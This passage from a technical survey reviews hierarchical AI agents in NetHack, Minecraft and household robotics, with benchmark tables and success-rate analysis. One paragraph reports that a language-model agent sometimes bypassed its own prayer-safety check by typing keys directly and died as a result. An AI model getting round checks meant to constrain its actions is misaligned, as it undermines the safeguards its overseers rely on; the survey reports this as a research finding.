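| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows that the language model's knowledge of the game was not enough for it to play by choosing keys itself, although its judgements were good enough to train the skills.

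Tasks with several parts were harder. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of games when it had to find the Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and only then reach the Oracle's level. If reaching the Mines and reaching the Oracle's level were independent, the agent would do both in about 13% of games, so most of the difficulty lies in making two unreliable journeys in one game. It succeeded 7.1% of the time on another task, which required it to reach experience level 4 before leaving the first dungeon level, then sell an item and survive for another 300 steps. The agents without a hierarchy never completed a multi-part task. The short programs can store facts such as "has already eaten in the Mines", which are hard to express in a single reward.

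Klissarov and colleagues also found that most skills failed to improve when each was trained in separate episodes. The Merchant skill, for example, can't be practised until the agent reaches a shop. When the skills were trained together, the basic ones took the agent to places where the advanced ones could learn. A network with a separate set of outputs for each skill also failed, possibly because the skills ran at different frequencies and disrupted one another's learning. A single set of outputs for game actions, with a label for the active skill, worked, and SOL later used this design.

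Of the five kinds of change, MaestroMotif therefore handles new combinations of known subtasks in new layouts. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that a task may need behaviour that no combination of the five skills can produce. Someone has to foresee such a task and describe another skill before training. A wand would help the agent little, because none of its skills involves magic.

### How far the agents are from winning

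SOL, HBS and MaestroMotif all play the early part of NetHack. The landmarks that distinguish them are within about the first ten levels, dozens of levels above the Amulet, and none of the three papers reports a win.

Language-model agents initially did even worse. BALROG, a set of game tests for these models, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment*. BALROG scores a new character at 0% and a win at 100%, measuring progress by dungeon level or experience level, whichever is further along. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models first tested, averaged 1.57%.

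*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) compared ready-made skills written as code with primitive actions, without any training on the game. GPT-5 averaged 4.64% with skills and 1.78% with primitive actions, and it reached the fourth level in 84% of games instead of 3%. The skills also cut the cost of a game from about $50 to $6, because the model reasons before each decision and had fewer decisions to make.

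Later models write such skills themselves. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 improved its own program for playing NetHack from one game to the next. One part of the program controls prayer, which heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. The program blocks prayer when the conditions aren't right, so this check works like an option's initiation set. In an early game, the agent bypassed the check by typing the keys directly, and its character died with a score of 576. In a later game, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822. Even after that, agents sometimes bypassed the check and died, because the high-level policy could still type the keys directly.

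Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026 with a dwarven Valkyrie, after 37,140 turns and on its third attempt. Kenny believes this was the first win by a language model. Astra wrote its own tools, including helper programs for the tedious parts of play and files that served as its memory. Kenny wrote none of the code, despite having expected in January that a person would need to build an elaborate set of tools by hand. The agent could also consult the game's source code, which contains every rule, whereas SOL and HBS had to learn the rules by trial and error.

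One win in three attempts doesn't show how often the agent would win. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which tested language-model agents that keep a log of their play, notes that outcomes vary widely between independent runs. Ryan and colleagues add that earlier wins by handwritten programs, and Astra's too, depended on lucky dungeons and on characters that suit beginners. The first such programs won before any of the agents in this section existed, and one did so by predicting the game's random numbers.

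Ryan and colleagues used software that their company, Antithesis, makes for finding faults in programs by exploring many possible runs. People and AI agents wrote a partial description of how to play, and a search filled in the rest. The search finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. It can explore many possible continuations of a game, whereas SOL and HBS had to learn a policy that chooses well the first time, with one life, in a dungeon they had never seen.

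## HiSTEVE: a language-model planner above a learned player

A language model can play NetHack by typing, because the game waits for each command. Minecraft keeps running while the agent decides what to do, and even chopping a tree takes a steady stream of mouse movements that depend on what is on the screen. Some Minecraft agents avoid the problem by writing programs that control the character. Others pair a language-model planner with a low-level policy trained on images that uses the keyboard and mouse.

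The HiSTEVE paper presented the agent in October 2026 and tested how much each level contributes. It first improved the low-level policy, then kept that policy fixed and improved the planning.

### Three earlier planners

In 2023, researchers built three Minecraft agents of this kind, each with different assumptions about its skills. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained theirs, Plan4MC, without human recordings (*Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*). They found that reinforcement learning could teach skills such as harvesting a log only if the target was already close. An agent that moves at random on open plains gets about 5 blocks away in 500 steps, and the nearest tree is usually more than 20 blocks away. They therefore trained one policy to roam until it finds the target and others to handle it once it is near. Crafting took a single action,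 so the agent never had to learn the menus.

Plan4MC used ChatGPT once, before play began, to list what each skill consumes, requires and produces. A search program then worked back from the goal through a graph of these relationships to find a sequence of skills. The agent searched again after every skill, whether or not the skill had succeeded. Yuan and colleagues compared this with a version that planned once and stopped at the first failure, and with a version in which ChatGPT chose the skills during play. All three used the same trained skills. The figures are average success rates on ten tasks per group.

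| Task group | One plan, one attempt per skill | New search after each skill | ChatGPT choosing during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 18.3% | 41.7% | 26.0% |
| Mining stone | 0% | 29.3% | 6.7% |
| Mining ore | 0% | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Animals and monsters | 13.3% | 32.0% | 24.7% |

The tasks needed 25 planning steps on average, and most of the skills for handling targets worked less than half the time, so a plan that allowed no failures was unlikely to succeed. On the group of tasks with the shortest plans, ChatGPT did nearly as well as the search, but it made more mistakes on long plans.

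*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model a larger role. In its agent, DEPS, the language model writes a plan for a low-level policy trained by imitation. When a subtask fails, DEPS converts the game's internal data about the inventory and surroundings into text, and the language model explains the failure and writes a new plan.

Wang and colleagues also ran the planner in a text version of Minecraft that keeps only the recipes and mining rules and needs no low-level policy. The planner completed 70% of the tasks that involve iron and obtained a diamond half the time. In the full game, those rates were 13% and 0.6%. Most of the drop came from the low-level policy, though the planner also made many mistakes.

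*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of successful plans, which the agent searches by task and by what it currently sees. JARVIS-1 succeeded on 9.0% of attempts at tasks involving diamonds, compared with 2.4% for DEPS. It made a diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of 20-minute games and 12.5% of hour-long ones, while the extra time raised VPT's rate only from 2.5% to 3%. When its pickaxe wore out during a long search underground, JARVIS-1 planned again and made another, whereas VPT used unsuitable tools or crafted things it didn't need. JARVIS-1's remaining failures on diamond tasks often came from the low-level policy, which couldn't reliably follow even short instructions.

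### Subtasks that the low-level policy can do

HiSTEVE's planner is GPT-4o, a general language model that also accepts images. Its low-level policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs control actions. The developers built it from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both levels work only from what is on the screen, whereas DEPS and JARVIS-1 also received the inventory as text.

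HiSTEVE's planner chooses each subtask from a fixed set of templates and fills in the details. Without this restriction, it could set subtasks that are too vague for the low-level policy, or so narrow that the planner has to intervene constantly. Each template specifies the subtask's inputs, when it may start, what the screen shows when it has succeeded, how to recognise failure, and how many steps it may take. A template for mining iron ore, for example, might require a stone pickaxe at the start and new ore in the inventory at the end.

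The start and end conditions correspond to an option's initiation set and termination condition. One network carries out all the subtasks by following written instructions, whereas each option in the four-rooms grid has its own policy.

The planner chooses one subtask at a time. HiSTEVE first removes the templates whose start conditions don't hold, then gives the planner the goal, recent images, the remaining templates and relevant memories. If the task needs ten logs, HiSTEVE runs a series of short subtasks, and after each one it subtracts the logs it has confirmed, so it never counts the same log twice. Unlike Dreamer 4, which followed a fixed list, HiSTEVE can go back and make a second pickaxe if the first breaks.

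The memory has four parts:

- Working memory holds the goal, the current subtask, confirmed progress, what is still missing and recent failures.
- Episodic memory records each attempt, its result and its cost.
- Procedural memory records which subtasks depend on which others, based only on successful attempts.
- World memory holds landmarks and where they are in relation to one another.

The agent records progress only after confirming it on the screen. The developers block its access to records of previous runs in the same world to keep it from replaying a route it found in an earlier test.

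### Deciding when a subtask is finished

HiSTEVE uses a separate network, the completion detector, to judge from moving images whether a subtask is finished, because it can't list the cells where a subtask ends, as the designer of a grid world can for an option. The detector takes four frames from the previous 0.8 seconds, along with the low-level policy's internal representation of the current frame and the instruction, and outputs the probability that the subtask is complete. HiSTEVE stops the subtask if this probability exceeds a threshold twice in a row, or if the subtask runs out of steps.

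The developers trained the detector on recordings of human play, where changes in the inventory and other game events show when each subtask ended. They compared it with general models on 4,674 new examples, half showing finished subtasks and half showing unfinished ones.

| Model | Correct overall | Finished subtasks recognised | Unfinished subtasks called finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 50.2% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
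| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 67.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 76.1% | 20.1% |
| HiSTEVE's detector, 1.4 billion parameters | 86.3% | 86.5% | 14.0% |

Qwen3.5 almost always answered "not finished", which is right half the time on a balanced set. The detector did best despite being much smaller than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the general models had not been trained for this task.

A 14% error rate would still cause trouble in play, because the agent runs the detector repeatedly during each subtask. If errors were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur on about 2% of checks. Errors probably cluster because neighbouring frames look so similar, which would make double false alarms more common.

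HiSTEVE therefore treats the detector's signal only as a reason to pause and check. The planning layer (the planner, its memory and the checks around it) inspects recent images before it records anything. Ore counts as mined only when it appears in the inventory, and a tool counts as crafted only when the agent has taken it out of the crafting menu. If the subtask succeeded, the agent moves on. If it is incomplete but recoverable, the agent tries to recover. Otherwise, the planner chooses a new subtask. A false alarm then wastes some time but isn't recorded as progress in the agent's memory.

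### Training the low-level policy

Mouse movements turn the camera while the character is walking but move a cursor when a menu is open. The developers found that these two kinds of control interfered with each other when they trained one network on both. They gave the network separate symbols for the two kinds of mouse movement and separate scaling factors inside each layer, and shared everything else. These changes raised success on short tasks from 41.1% to 80.7%.

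The low-level policy trains in three stages:

1. It learns facts about Minecraft from written questions and answers, captioned screenshots and questions about images.
2. It learns by imitation to turn an instruction and a screen image into key presses and mouse movements, using human recordings and some demonstrations generated by scripts.
3. It improves through reinforcement learning, in which it makes several attempts at the same subtask from the same starting point.

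In the third stage, the developers score each attempt on whether it succeeded, how far it got, what it cost and what went wrong. They convert the scores to an advantage, which is positive for attempts that did better than the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four attempts score 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.35. The first attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the others less likely.

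This also penalises the good opening moves of an attempt that failed later. The developers therefore find moments when a successful and a failed attempt were in matching situations, and train the network to prefer what the successful one did next. They mix in recordings of ordinary play to keep the network from losing the skills it already has.

### Better playing and better planning

The developers tested the agent on short tasks using MineStudio Bench, which has 20 tasks such as mining a block or smelting an item, and a second set called OpenHA. For long tasks they used LongBench, which gives the agent only a final goal and records its progress with hidden checkpoints.

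| Version of HiSTEVE | MineStudio | OpenHA | Long tasks completed | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4% | 29.5% | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| Game knowledge, then imitation | 65.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Game knowledge, imitation and reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% | 21.9% |
| Same low-level policy, subtasks of fixed length | 81.2% | 37.8% | 10.7% | 17.9% |
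| Same low-level policy, full planning layer | 85.0% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised success on MineStudio by almost 16 points but did not change success on long tasks. With the low-level policy fixed, replacing subtasks of fixed length with the full planning layer more than doubled success on long tasks but barely changed the results on short ones. *HiSTEVE 1.0* concludes that a stronger low-level policy is not enough for long tasks.

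The other rows complicate that conclusion, because improving the low-level policy did help until the last stage. Adding game knowledge to the policy doubled long-task success, and separating the two kinds of mouse control raised it from 3.6% to 14.3%. Reinforcement learning may have added little because its gains were narrow. It raised the OpenHA score by only 2.4 points.

LongBench is also small, with 14 tasks and 49 checkpoints. Every long-task success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/28, so the smallest possible difference between two versions is about 3.6 points. The same low-level policy scored 14.3% in the training comparison and 10.7% with fixed-length subtasks, which differ by that minimum. The full planning layer adds about 11 or 14 points, depending on which of these scores is the baseline.

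The best competing agent was a version of OpenHA, a family of hierarchical Minecraft agents that shares its name with the benchmark. The next table gives the average success and standard deviation on the four families of long tasks.

| Task family | Number of tasks | Example | HiSTEVE | OpenHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and crafting | 4 | Making an iron tool | 42.9% ± 14.4 | 14.3% ± 7.9 |
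| Exploration and memory | 4 | Returning to a camp | 28.6% ± 12.5 | 7.1% ± 7.0 |
| Recovery | 3 | Continuing after a tool breaks | 14.3% ± 5.3 | 2.9% ± 3.9 |
| Open-ended | 3 | Cooking dinner | 14.3% ± 10.2 | 1.4% ± 2.4 |

HiSTEVE led in every family, but the large standard deviations make the size of its lead uncertain. On the short OpenHA tasks, the two agents scored almost the same, 37.4% and 36.8%. HiSTEVE did better at acting in the world and worse at using menus.

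### How failures compound

HiSTEVE completed 85% of the short MineStudio tasks. Suppose that a long task consists of ten subtasks, each with an 85% chance of success, and that one failure ends the task. The chance of completing it is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

If the agent may retry each subtask once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a subtask fails only when both attempts do. That happens 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so the chance of completing the whole task becomes

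(1 − 0.15²)¹⁰ = 0.9775¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

One retry per subtask would therefore raise overall success from 20% to 80%, whereas raising each subtask's success rate from 85% to 90% without retries would raise it only to 35%. Checking and retrying would be far more valuable than any realistic improvement to the low-level policy.

The average also hides the weakest skills. HiSTEVE succeeded at 93.3% of mining tasks and 66.7% of crafting tasks on MineStudio. At these rates, a chain of five mining and five crafting subtasks would succeed only about 9% of the time without retries, mostly because of crafting failures.

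The measured results don't fit this model. Reinforcement learning raised success on short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, which would raise overall success on a chain of ten independent subtasks from about 1% to 12%, but success on long tasks didn't change. The prediction is rough because LongBench tasks vary in length and involve different subtasks from MineStudio's, but the predicted increase was large.

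Failures in a real game tend to have causes that persist. If there are no trees nearby, a second attempt to collect wood will fail like the first. The low-level policy is also the same network on each attempt, so an agent that gets stuck behind a block may well get stuck there again when given the same instruction.

Suppose, for illustration, that in 10% of cases something about the situation makes a subtask impossible until the agent does something different, and that in the other 90% it succeeds often enough to keep the average at 85%. One retry per subtask now raises the chance of completing ten subtasks from 20% to about 34%, and unlimited retries can't raise it above 35% (0.9¹⁰). To do better, the agent has to change the situation before it tries again.

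Plan4MC's search did this to some extent. When the agent failed to collect wool, for example, the search sent it to find another sheep. Comparing one attempt with repeated planning therefore tests more than the effect of plain retries.

*HiSTEVE 1.0* describes three ways in which one failure leads to another. First, the agent may leave a crafting menu half filled, so its next attempt starts from a state that does not appear in the human recordings. The same kind of mismatch can make a household robot fail when it switches skills. Second, the agent may find a useful place and later be unable to return to it. Third, recovery attempts use up steps needed for the rest of the task, so too many can make the task fail even if each recovery eventually succeeds.

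The paper's averages give little support to its claim that HiSTEVE often gets through much of a task before failing. The agent completed 25.0% of long tasks and reached 28.6% of the checkpoints. If successful runs pass nearly all their checkpoints, they account for most of that 28.6%, and the failed runs must have reached few. In that case, many of the failures happened early, before errors could compound over a long chain of subtasks.

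### Remembering what things are for

Some subgoals fail because the agent spends too long looking for what it needs. Plan4MC handled this with a roaming policy. Cheng and Chen's agent, WISE, uses a memory of what it has seen and what each thing is useful for. WISE receives a list of subtasks rather than making the overall plan itself. It decides which subtask to do next and passes instructions to Steve-1, an earlier low-level policy built on VPT.

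An earlier agent, MrSteve, also remembers where it has been, but it finds memories by comparing images with the description of the task. This often fails when the agent saw the object from a different angle. WISE sends selected images to GPT-4o, which identifies the objects in them and what each can provide. WISE then stores these facts as links in a graph. If the agent later needs beef, it follows the link from beef to cow and then to the place where it saw a cow. The agent can keep moving while GPT-4o works in the background.

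WISE ranks the remaining subtasks by a priority score:

priority = 0.3U + 0.5A + 0.2(1 − N)

- U depends on the subtask's place in the original list, from 1 for the first to 0 for the last.
- A is 1 if the agent remembers something that would help with the subtask, and 0 otherwise.
- N is the distance to that thing, from 0 for no distance to 1 for the far side of the map or an unknown location.

Suppose the list is water, logs, beef, and the agent has just passed a cow but has seen no water or trees. If the cow is a tenth of the maximum distance away, beef scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68, while water scores 0.3 and logs 0.15, so the agent goes for the cow first. If it had also seen a pond at the same distance, water would score 0.98 and stay first. DEPS used a simpler version of this idea. It estimated how long each interchangeable subtask would take and chose the quickest.

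Cheng and Chen tested two kinds of task in which resources are far apart. In one, the agent collects a rare item, then a common one, and has to return to where it found the rare one. In the other, it collects three items in any order.

| Agent | Return to the first item | Three items in any order |
|---|---|---|
| Steve-1 | 0% | 0% |
| MrSteve | 32% | 33% |
| WISE | 62% | 77% |

On the second task, WISE's successful runs took 4,620 steps on average and MrSteve's took 8,040. Removing the memory graph reduced success the most, from 77% to 31%. With GPT-4o's object labels but no links, success was 56%. Replacing WISE's method of exploring the map with MrSteve's reduced success to 45%, and keeping the subtasks in their original order reduced it to 62%.

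WISE and MrSteve both use Steve-1 to carry out instructions, so the results show that a low-level policy can look much weaker than it is when it has to search for everything from scratch. But Cheng and Chen ran all these tests on one fixed map. They leave it to future work to test how much of the gain carries over to other landscapes.

### Learning from failed attempts

Unlike WISE, which stores facts about the world, the agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) stores lessons from its own attempts. After each subtask, MineEvolve records changes in the agent's position and inventory, the type of any failure, and whether the agent made progress. It marks an attempt as stagnant if the subtask is unfinished and a combined measure of movement, inventory changes and task progress is below a threshold.

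A language model turns successful sequences into skills, which specify when to use a series of steps and how to check the result. It turns repeated or stagnant failures into remedies, which describe a warning sign and a repair. For example, if the agent keeps moving near a block without collecting anything, the repair might be to clear the way or take another route. If it can't craft a tool because it has no crafting table, the remedy adds the missing step. MineEvolve rejects general advice such as "try again" and rewrites only the unfinished part of the plan.

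Remedies address failures with persistent causes by changing the situation before the next attempt. The developers tested MineEvolve on 70 tasks with five language models as the planner. The agents in the next table all used Steve-1 as their low-level policy, except Optimus-2, which has its own. Hard tasks are those that involve iron, redstone (a material for building circuits), diamonds or armour.

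| Agent | Easy tasks, GPT-5.5 | Hard tasks, GPT-5.5 | Hard tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 61.3% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 72.4% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
| Optimus-1 | 75.3% | 31.4% | 29.9% |
| Optimus-2 | 75.6% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| MineEvolve | 77.0% | 40.2% | 37.1% |

How an agent used its experience mattered more than which language model planned. MineEvolve's score on hard tasks ranged from 32% to 40% across the five language models, while different agents sharing one language model and low-level policy scored from 12% to 40%. This agrees with HiSTEVE's result that better planning can improve performance without changing the low-level policy.

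Detailed feedback accounted for much of the gain. With Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner, success on hard tasks was 37.1% when remedies came from the full record of each attempt, 30.0% when the language model wrote a general reflection on the attempt, and 27.1% when its only feedback was whether the subtask had succeeded.

MineEvolve's record relies on data the game supplies, such as the exact inventory and the agent's coordinates. HiSTEVE has to infer this information from the screen, so MineEvolve's remedies are harder to copy there. MineEvolve also notes that an agent for a different environment would need new feedback categories and checks.

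### Goals outside the templates

These agents can handle new layouts and new combinations of known subtasks. Eleven of LongBench's 14 tasks start in an ordinary generated world with an empty inventory, and the planner has to work out the sequence of subtasks.

However, the planner's ability to do this comes largely from what people have written about Minecraft. When Wang and colleagues tried different language models in JARVIS-1, an open model with 70 billion parameters did poorly, especially on long tasks, because it knew little about the game. After extra training on text about Minecraft, a model with 13 billion parameters did about as well as ChatGPT. If a new version of the game changed the recipes, the planner's knowledge would be out of date until the agent learned from its failures.

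HiSTEVE uses hand-written templates, and adding a new kind of subtask requires more training data and further training for the low-level policy. HiSTEVE doesn't update either level's network during play. MineEvolve can add skills as it plays, but only by arranging steps that the low-level policy can already carry out. It discards any other skills before they reach its memory.

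## Household robots in unfamiliar homes

Several recent household robots divide the work as HiSTEVE does, with a language model picking the next subtask and a vision-language-action model carrying it out. Homes add a difficulty because drawers differ from one kitchen to the next, whereas every crafting table in Minecraft looks and works the same.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that was tested only in places absent from its training. Like most models of this kind, it learned by imitation, without any reward. People operated robots by remote control, and a network learned to reproduce the recorded movements.

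### One network for both levels

π0.5 controls a wheeled robot with two arms and four cameras. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", the network first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces a movement:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ̂)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the command, ℓ̂ is the subtask and a is the movement. The first factor on the right is the planner and the second is the low-level policy. The movement depends on the subtask but not on the original command, so the low-level policy can't correct a badly chosen subtask.

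Each movement lasts one second and consists of 50 sets of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base. No other program plans a path or checks for collisions. The network writes a subtask less often than it produces movements. It has no separate completion detector, so a subtask ends when the network writes a different one.

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on a mixture of data:

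| Data | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| About 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes | The same robots and similar chores to the tests |
| Fixed robot arms in many homes | More rooms and objects |
| Various robots in laboratories | More tasks, from folding shirts to grinding coffee |
| Handwritten subtask labels on the robot recordings | Which step suits which scene |
| Captioned images and questions about images from the web | Knowledge of objects that no robot has handled |
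| Recordings of people directing a robot step by step in words | Good sequences of subtasks |

The wheeled robots supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The second stage specialised the network for household chores and added the spoken directions.

### Scores in new homes

The main tests used four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Robots earned points for partial progress. With four dishes, for example, a robot got one point for each dish it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but put none in the sink would score 50%.

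Black and colleagues ran the first three chores in three real homes, ten times each, and π0.5 succeeded consistently. Many of these chores took two to five minutes. All four chores appeared in the training data, so only the layouts and objects were new.

To measure how much variety the robot needs, the researchers trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. Average scores in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

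Data from the 104 homes was not enough on its own. Versions of the model trained without data from other robots and tasks did significantly worse, even when they had trained in the test homes.

In another test, the robot was told to move one of five objects on a counter in an unseen kitchen. A robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right object at most about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence's summary of the work, *π0.5* (2025), gives the results for versions that lacked one data source.

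| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: right one chosen | Familiar: moved successfully | New kinds of object: right one chosen | New: moved successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The new kinds of object, such as a funnel and safety goggles, were tested with only one destination, a drawer, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. In each half, the full model moved nearly every object it chose correctly, and most of its errors came from choosing the wrong one. Without the laboratory recordings, the robot also failed to move about a quarter of the new objects it had chosen correctly, so broader experience improved how it handled objects as well as how it chose them.

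### With and without the subtask step

Black and colleagues then varied how the robot chose its subtasks. Each variant performed the four chores in mock homes, with about 40 trials in all.

- The full model, which writes a subtask before moving, did best.
- The same model without the subtask step at run time came second.
- A model that had never trained on subtask labels did significantly worse.
- A human expert who chose the subtasks did slightly worse than the full model.
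- GPT-4, choosing from a list of common subtasks, did worst.

Much of the benefit therefore came from training on the labels rather than from writing out a subtask during the chore. Similarly, the shadow agent in the ant experiments was flat but learned well from a hierarchical agent's data. Learning to predict the subtask probably teaches the network which features of a scene matter.

The labels mattered most for the drawer and the dishes. The planner also depended on the recordings of people directing the robot. Performance fell significantly without them, even though they made up only about 11% of the high-level examples from wheeled robots.

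The human expert gave no advantage, which suggests that the choice of subtask wasn't limiting the robot on these chores. This holds only for short, familiar chores. A person might still plan much better than π0.5 when deciding how to cook dinner in a strange kitchen.

### Separate planners

Two months before π0.5, *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) presented a version of the design with two networks. Every second, or immediately if the user speaks, the planner reads the camera images and the user's request and writes a short command. The low-level policy that carries out the command is π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

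Hi Robot has to handle requests such as "bus all the yellowish things" while clearing a table, or a sandwich order from someone allergic to pickles. Recordings of robots rarely contain such requests, so Shi and colleagues cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds, asked a vision-language model to invent requests that could have led to each skill, and trained the planner on the invented requests.

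Hi Robot followed instructions better than a flat policy, including one trained on the same invented requests. The flat policy often went back to clearing everything off the table. GPT-4o, used as the planner, often lost track of the task once the robot started moving, and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert gave the commands, the low-level policy worked almost perfectly, so most failures came from reasoning, not movement. But Shi and colleagues had training data for each of the three kinds of task, so this was an easier test of movement than an unfamiliar home would be.

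Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also pairs two models. The planner can search the web, for example to find out which bin a piece of rubbish belongs in, and it determines when each step is finished. If the planner's instruction is to put a rain jacket in the suitcase, the action model may divide this into smaller steps, such as picking up the jacket, and then into individual arm movements, which it describes in words before making them.

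On eight long tasks, the action model alone scored at most 44% for progress, while the action model and planner together often scored close to 80%. The researchers also replaced the planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without the planner's extra training in reasoning about physical scenes, and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised planner |
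|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounted for most of the improvement. Action failures also fell, although the action model was unchanged, perhaps because the specialised planner gave it clearer or more feasible steps. With that planner, planning and action caused equal numbers of failures.

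### Where reinforcement learning comes in

These robots have the structure of hierarchical reinforcement learning, but they learn mostly by imitation. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, to make a robot faster and more reliable at a task it can already do.

*π*0.6* (2025) describes a method for this called RECAP, which starts with human demonstrations and adds the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who step in when the robot goes wrong. A value function trained on this experience estimates how well each attempt is going. Each action gets a yes-or-no label showing whether it improved the robot's prospects enough, which is a simplified form of the advantage used to train HiSTEVE. The policy still learns by copying, but it receives the label as an input, so at run time it can be given the "yes" label to elicit the better kind of action.

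Physical Intelligence trained specialist models this way for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. Its next general model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), learned from recordings of the specialists' attempts, which people had rated for quality and marked for mistakes. The general model matched the specialists on all these tasks and was faster at some laundry tasks and at building boxes.

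In this line of work, reinforcement learning improves the low-level policy, while the planner learns from labels and spoken directions. Physical Intelligence continued this work in March 2026, announcing a method that uses its pretrained models to speed up reinforcement learning on precise manipulation.

### Skills that start in the wrong position

Separately trained skills often fail at the hand-off, because one leaves the robot in a position the next can't start from. This can happen even when each skill passes its own tests. Suppose one skill learns to pick up a mug and another learns to put it on a shelf, always starting with the handle in the gripper. If the first skill takes the mug by the rim, the second starts from a position it has never practised and may hit the shelf.

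One remedy is to let the second skill practise from wherever the first one ends. But a skill that starts from more positions also tends to end in more positions, so each later skill must cope with a wider range. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) introduced T-STAR, a method that also trains the earlier skill to end where the next one can start. A second network learns to recognise these states, and the earlier skill earns extra reward for ending in one of them.

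T-STAR trains all the skills together and rewards each one for ending in a state from which the next can start. SOL's options in NetHack had no such reward. T-STAR succeeded at simulated furniture assembly where earlier chaining methods failed, but a person still had to define the subtasks.

*Sequential Dexterity* (2023) applied a related idea to a robot hand that builds structures from blocks. A function estimates whether the next skill is likely to succeed from the current state. The system uses this estimate to fine-tune the earlier skills and, at run time, to choose a skill. It can go back after a failure or skip a step that is already done. The skills transferred from simulation to a real hand without further training.

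Using a single network for all subtasks reduces the problem. π0.5 learned from recordings of whole chores, so its examples of putting a plate in the sink begin with the grip the operator had just used to pick it up. π0.5 also never switches to a separately trained policy.

But the robot can still get into positions that no operator would put it in, and running subtasks in a new order creates hand-offs that no recording contains. The π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 papers don't report how often hand-offs fail, so the evidence doesn't show that the problem is solved. Training on a robot's own attempts should help, since these include the awkward positions it reaches. Ai and colleagues credit recordings of such attempts, including failures, with making π0.7 more robust.

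### New homes and new tasks in 2026

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and its planner uses the same architecture. The low-level policy can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look when the subtask is done, or a few seconds from now. A separate image model makes the picture. It can show details that words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge door.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying items or wiping up a spill. It did significantly better than π0.5. Since the instructions spelled out the steps, these scenarios mainly tested the low-level policy.

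Longer new tasks needed more help. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the robot was told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person named each step, such as opening the air fryer. The researchers then trained the planner on these spoken steps. On five new tasks, the robot performed roughly as well on its own as it had with a person directing it, without new recordings of movements for those tasks.

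The success rate was often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. With so much data, it is uncertain which tasks are unfamiliar. When the researchers searched for the source of the air-fryer skill, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some in a public dataset. The robot may have learned what an air fryer is from these recordings, from the web or from both.

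In September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure ran a larger test of familiar chores. Its Helix 2.5 model had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. It completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), gives the total as 237 successes in 420 blind trials.

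The robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports no partial credit. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

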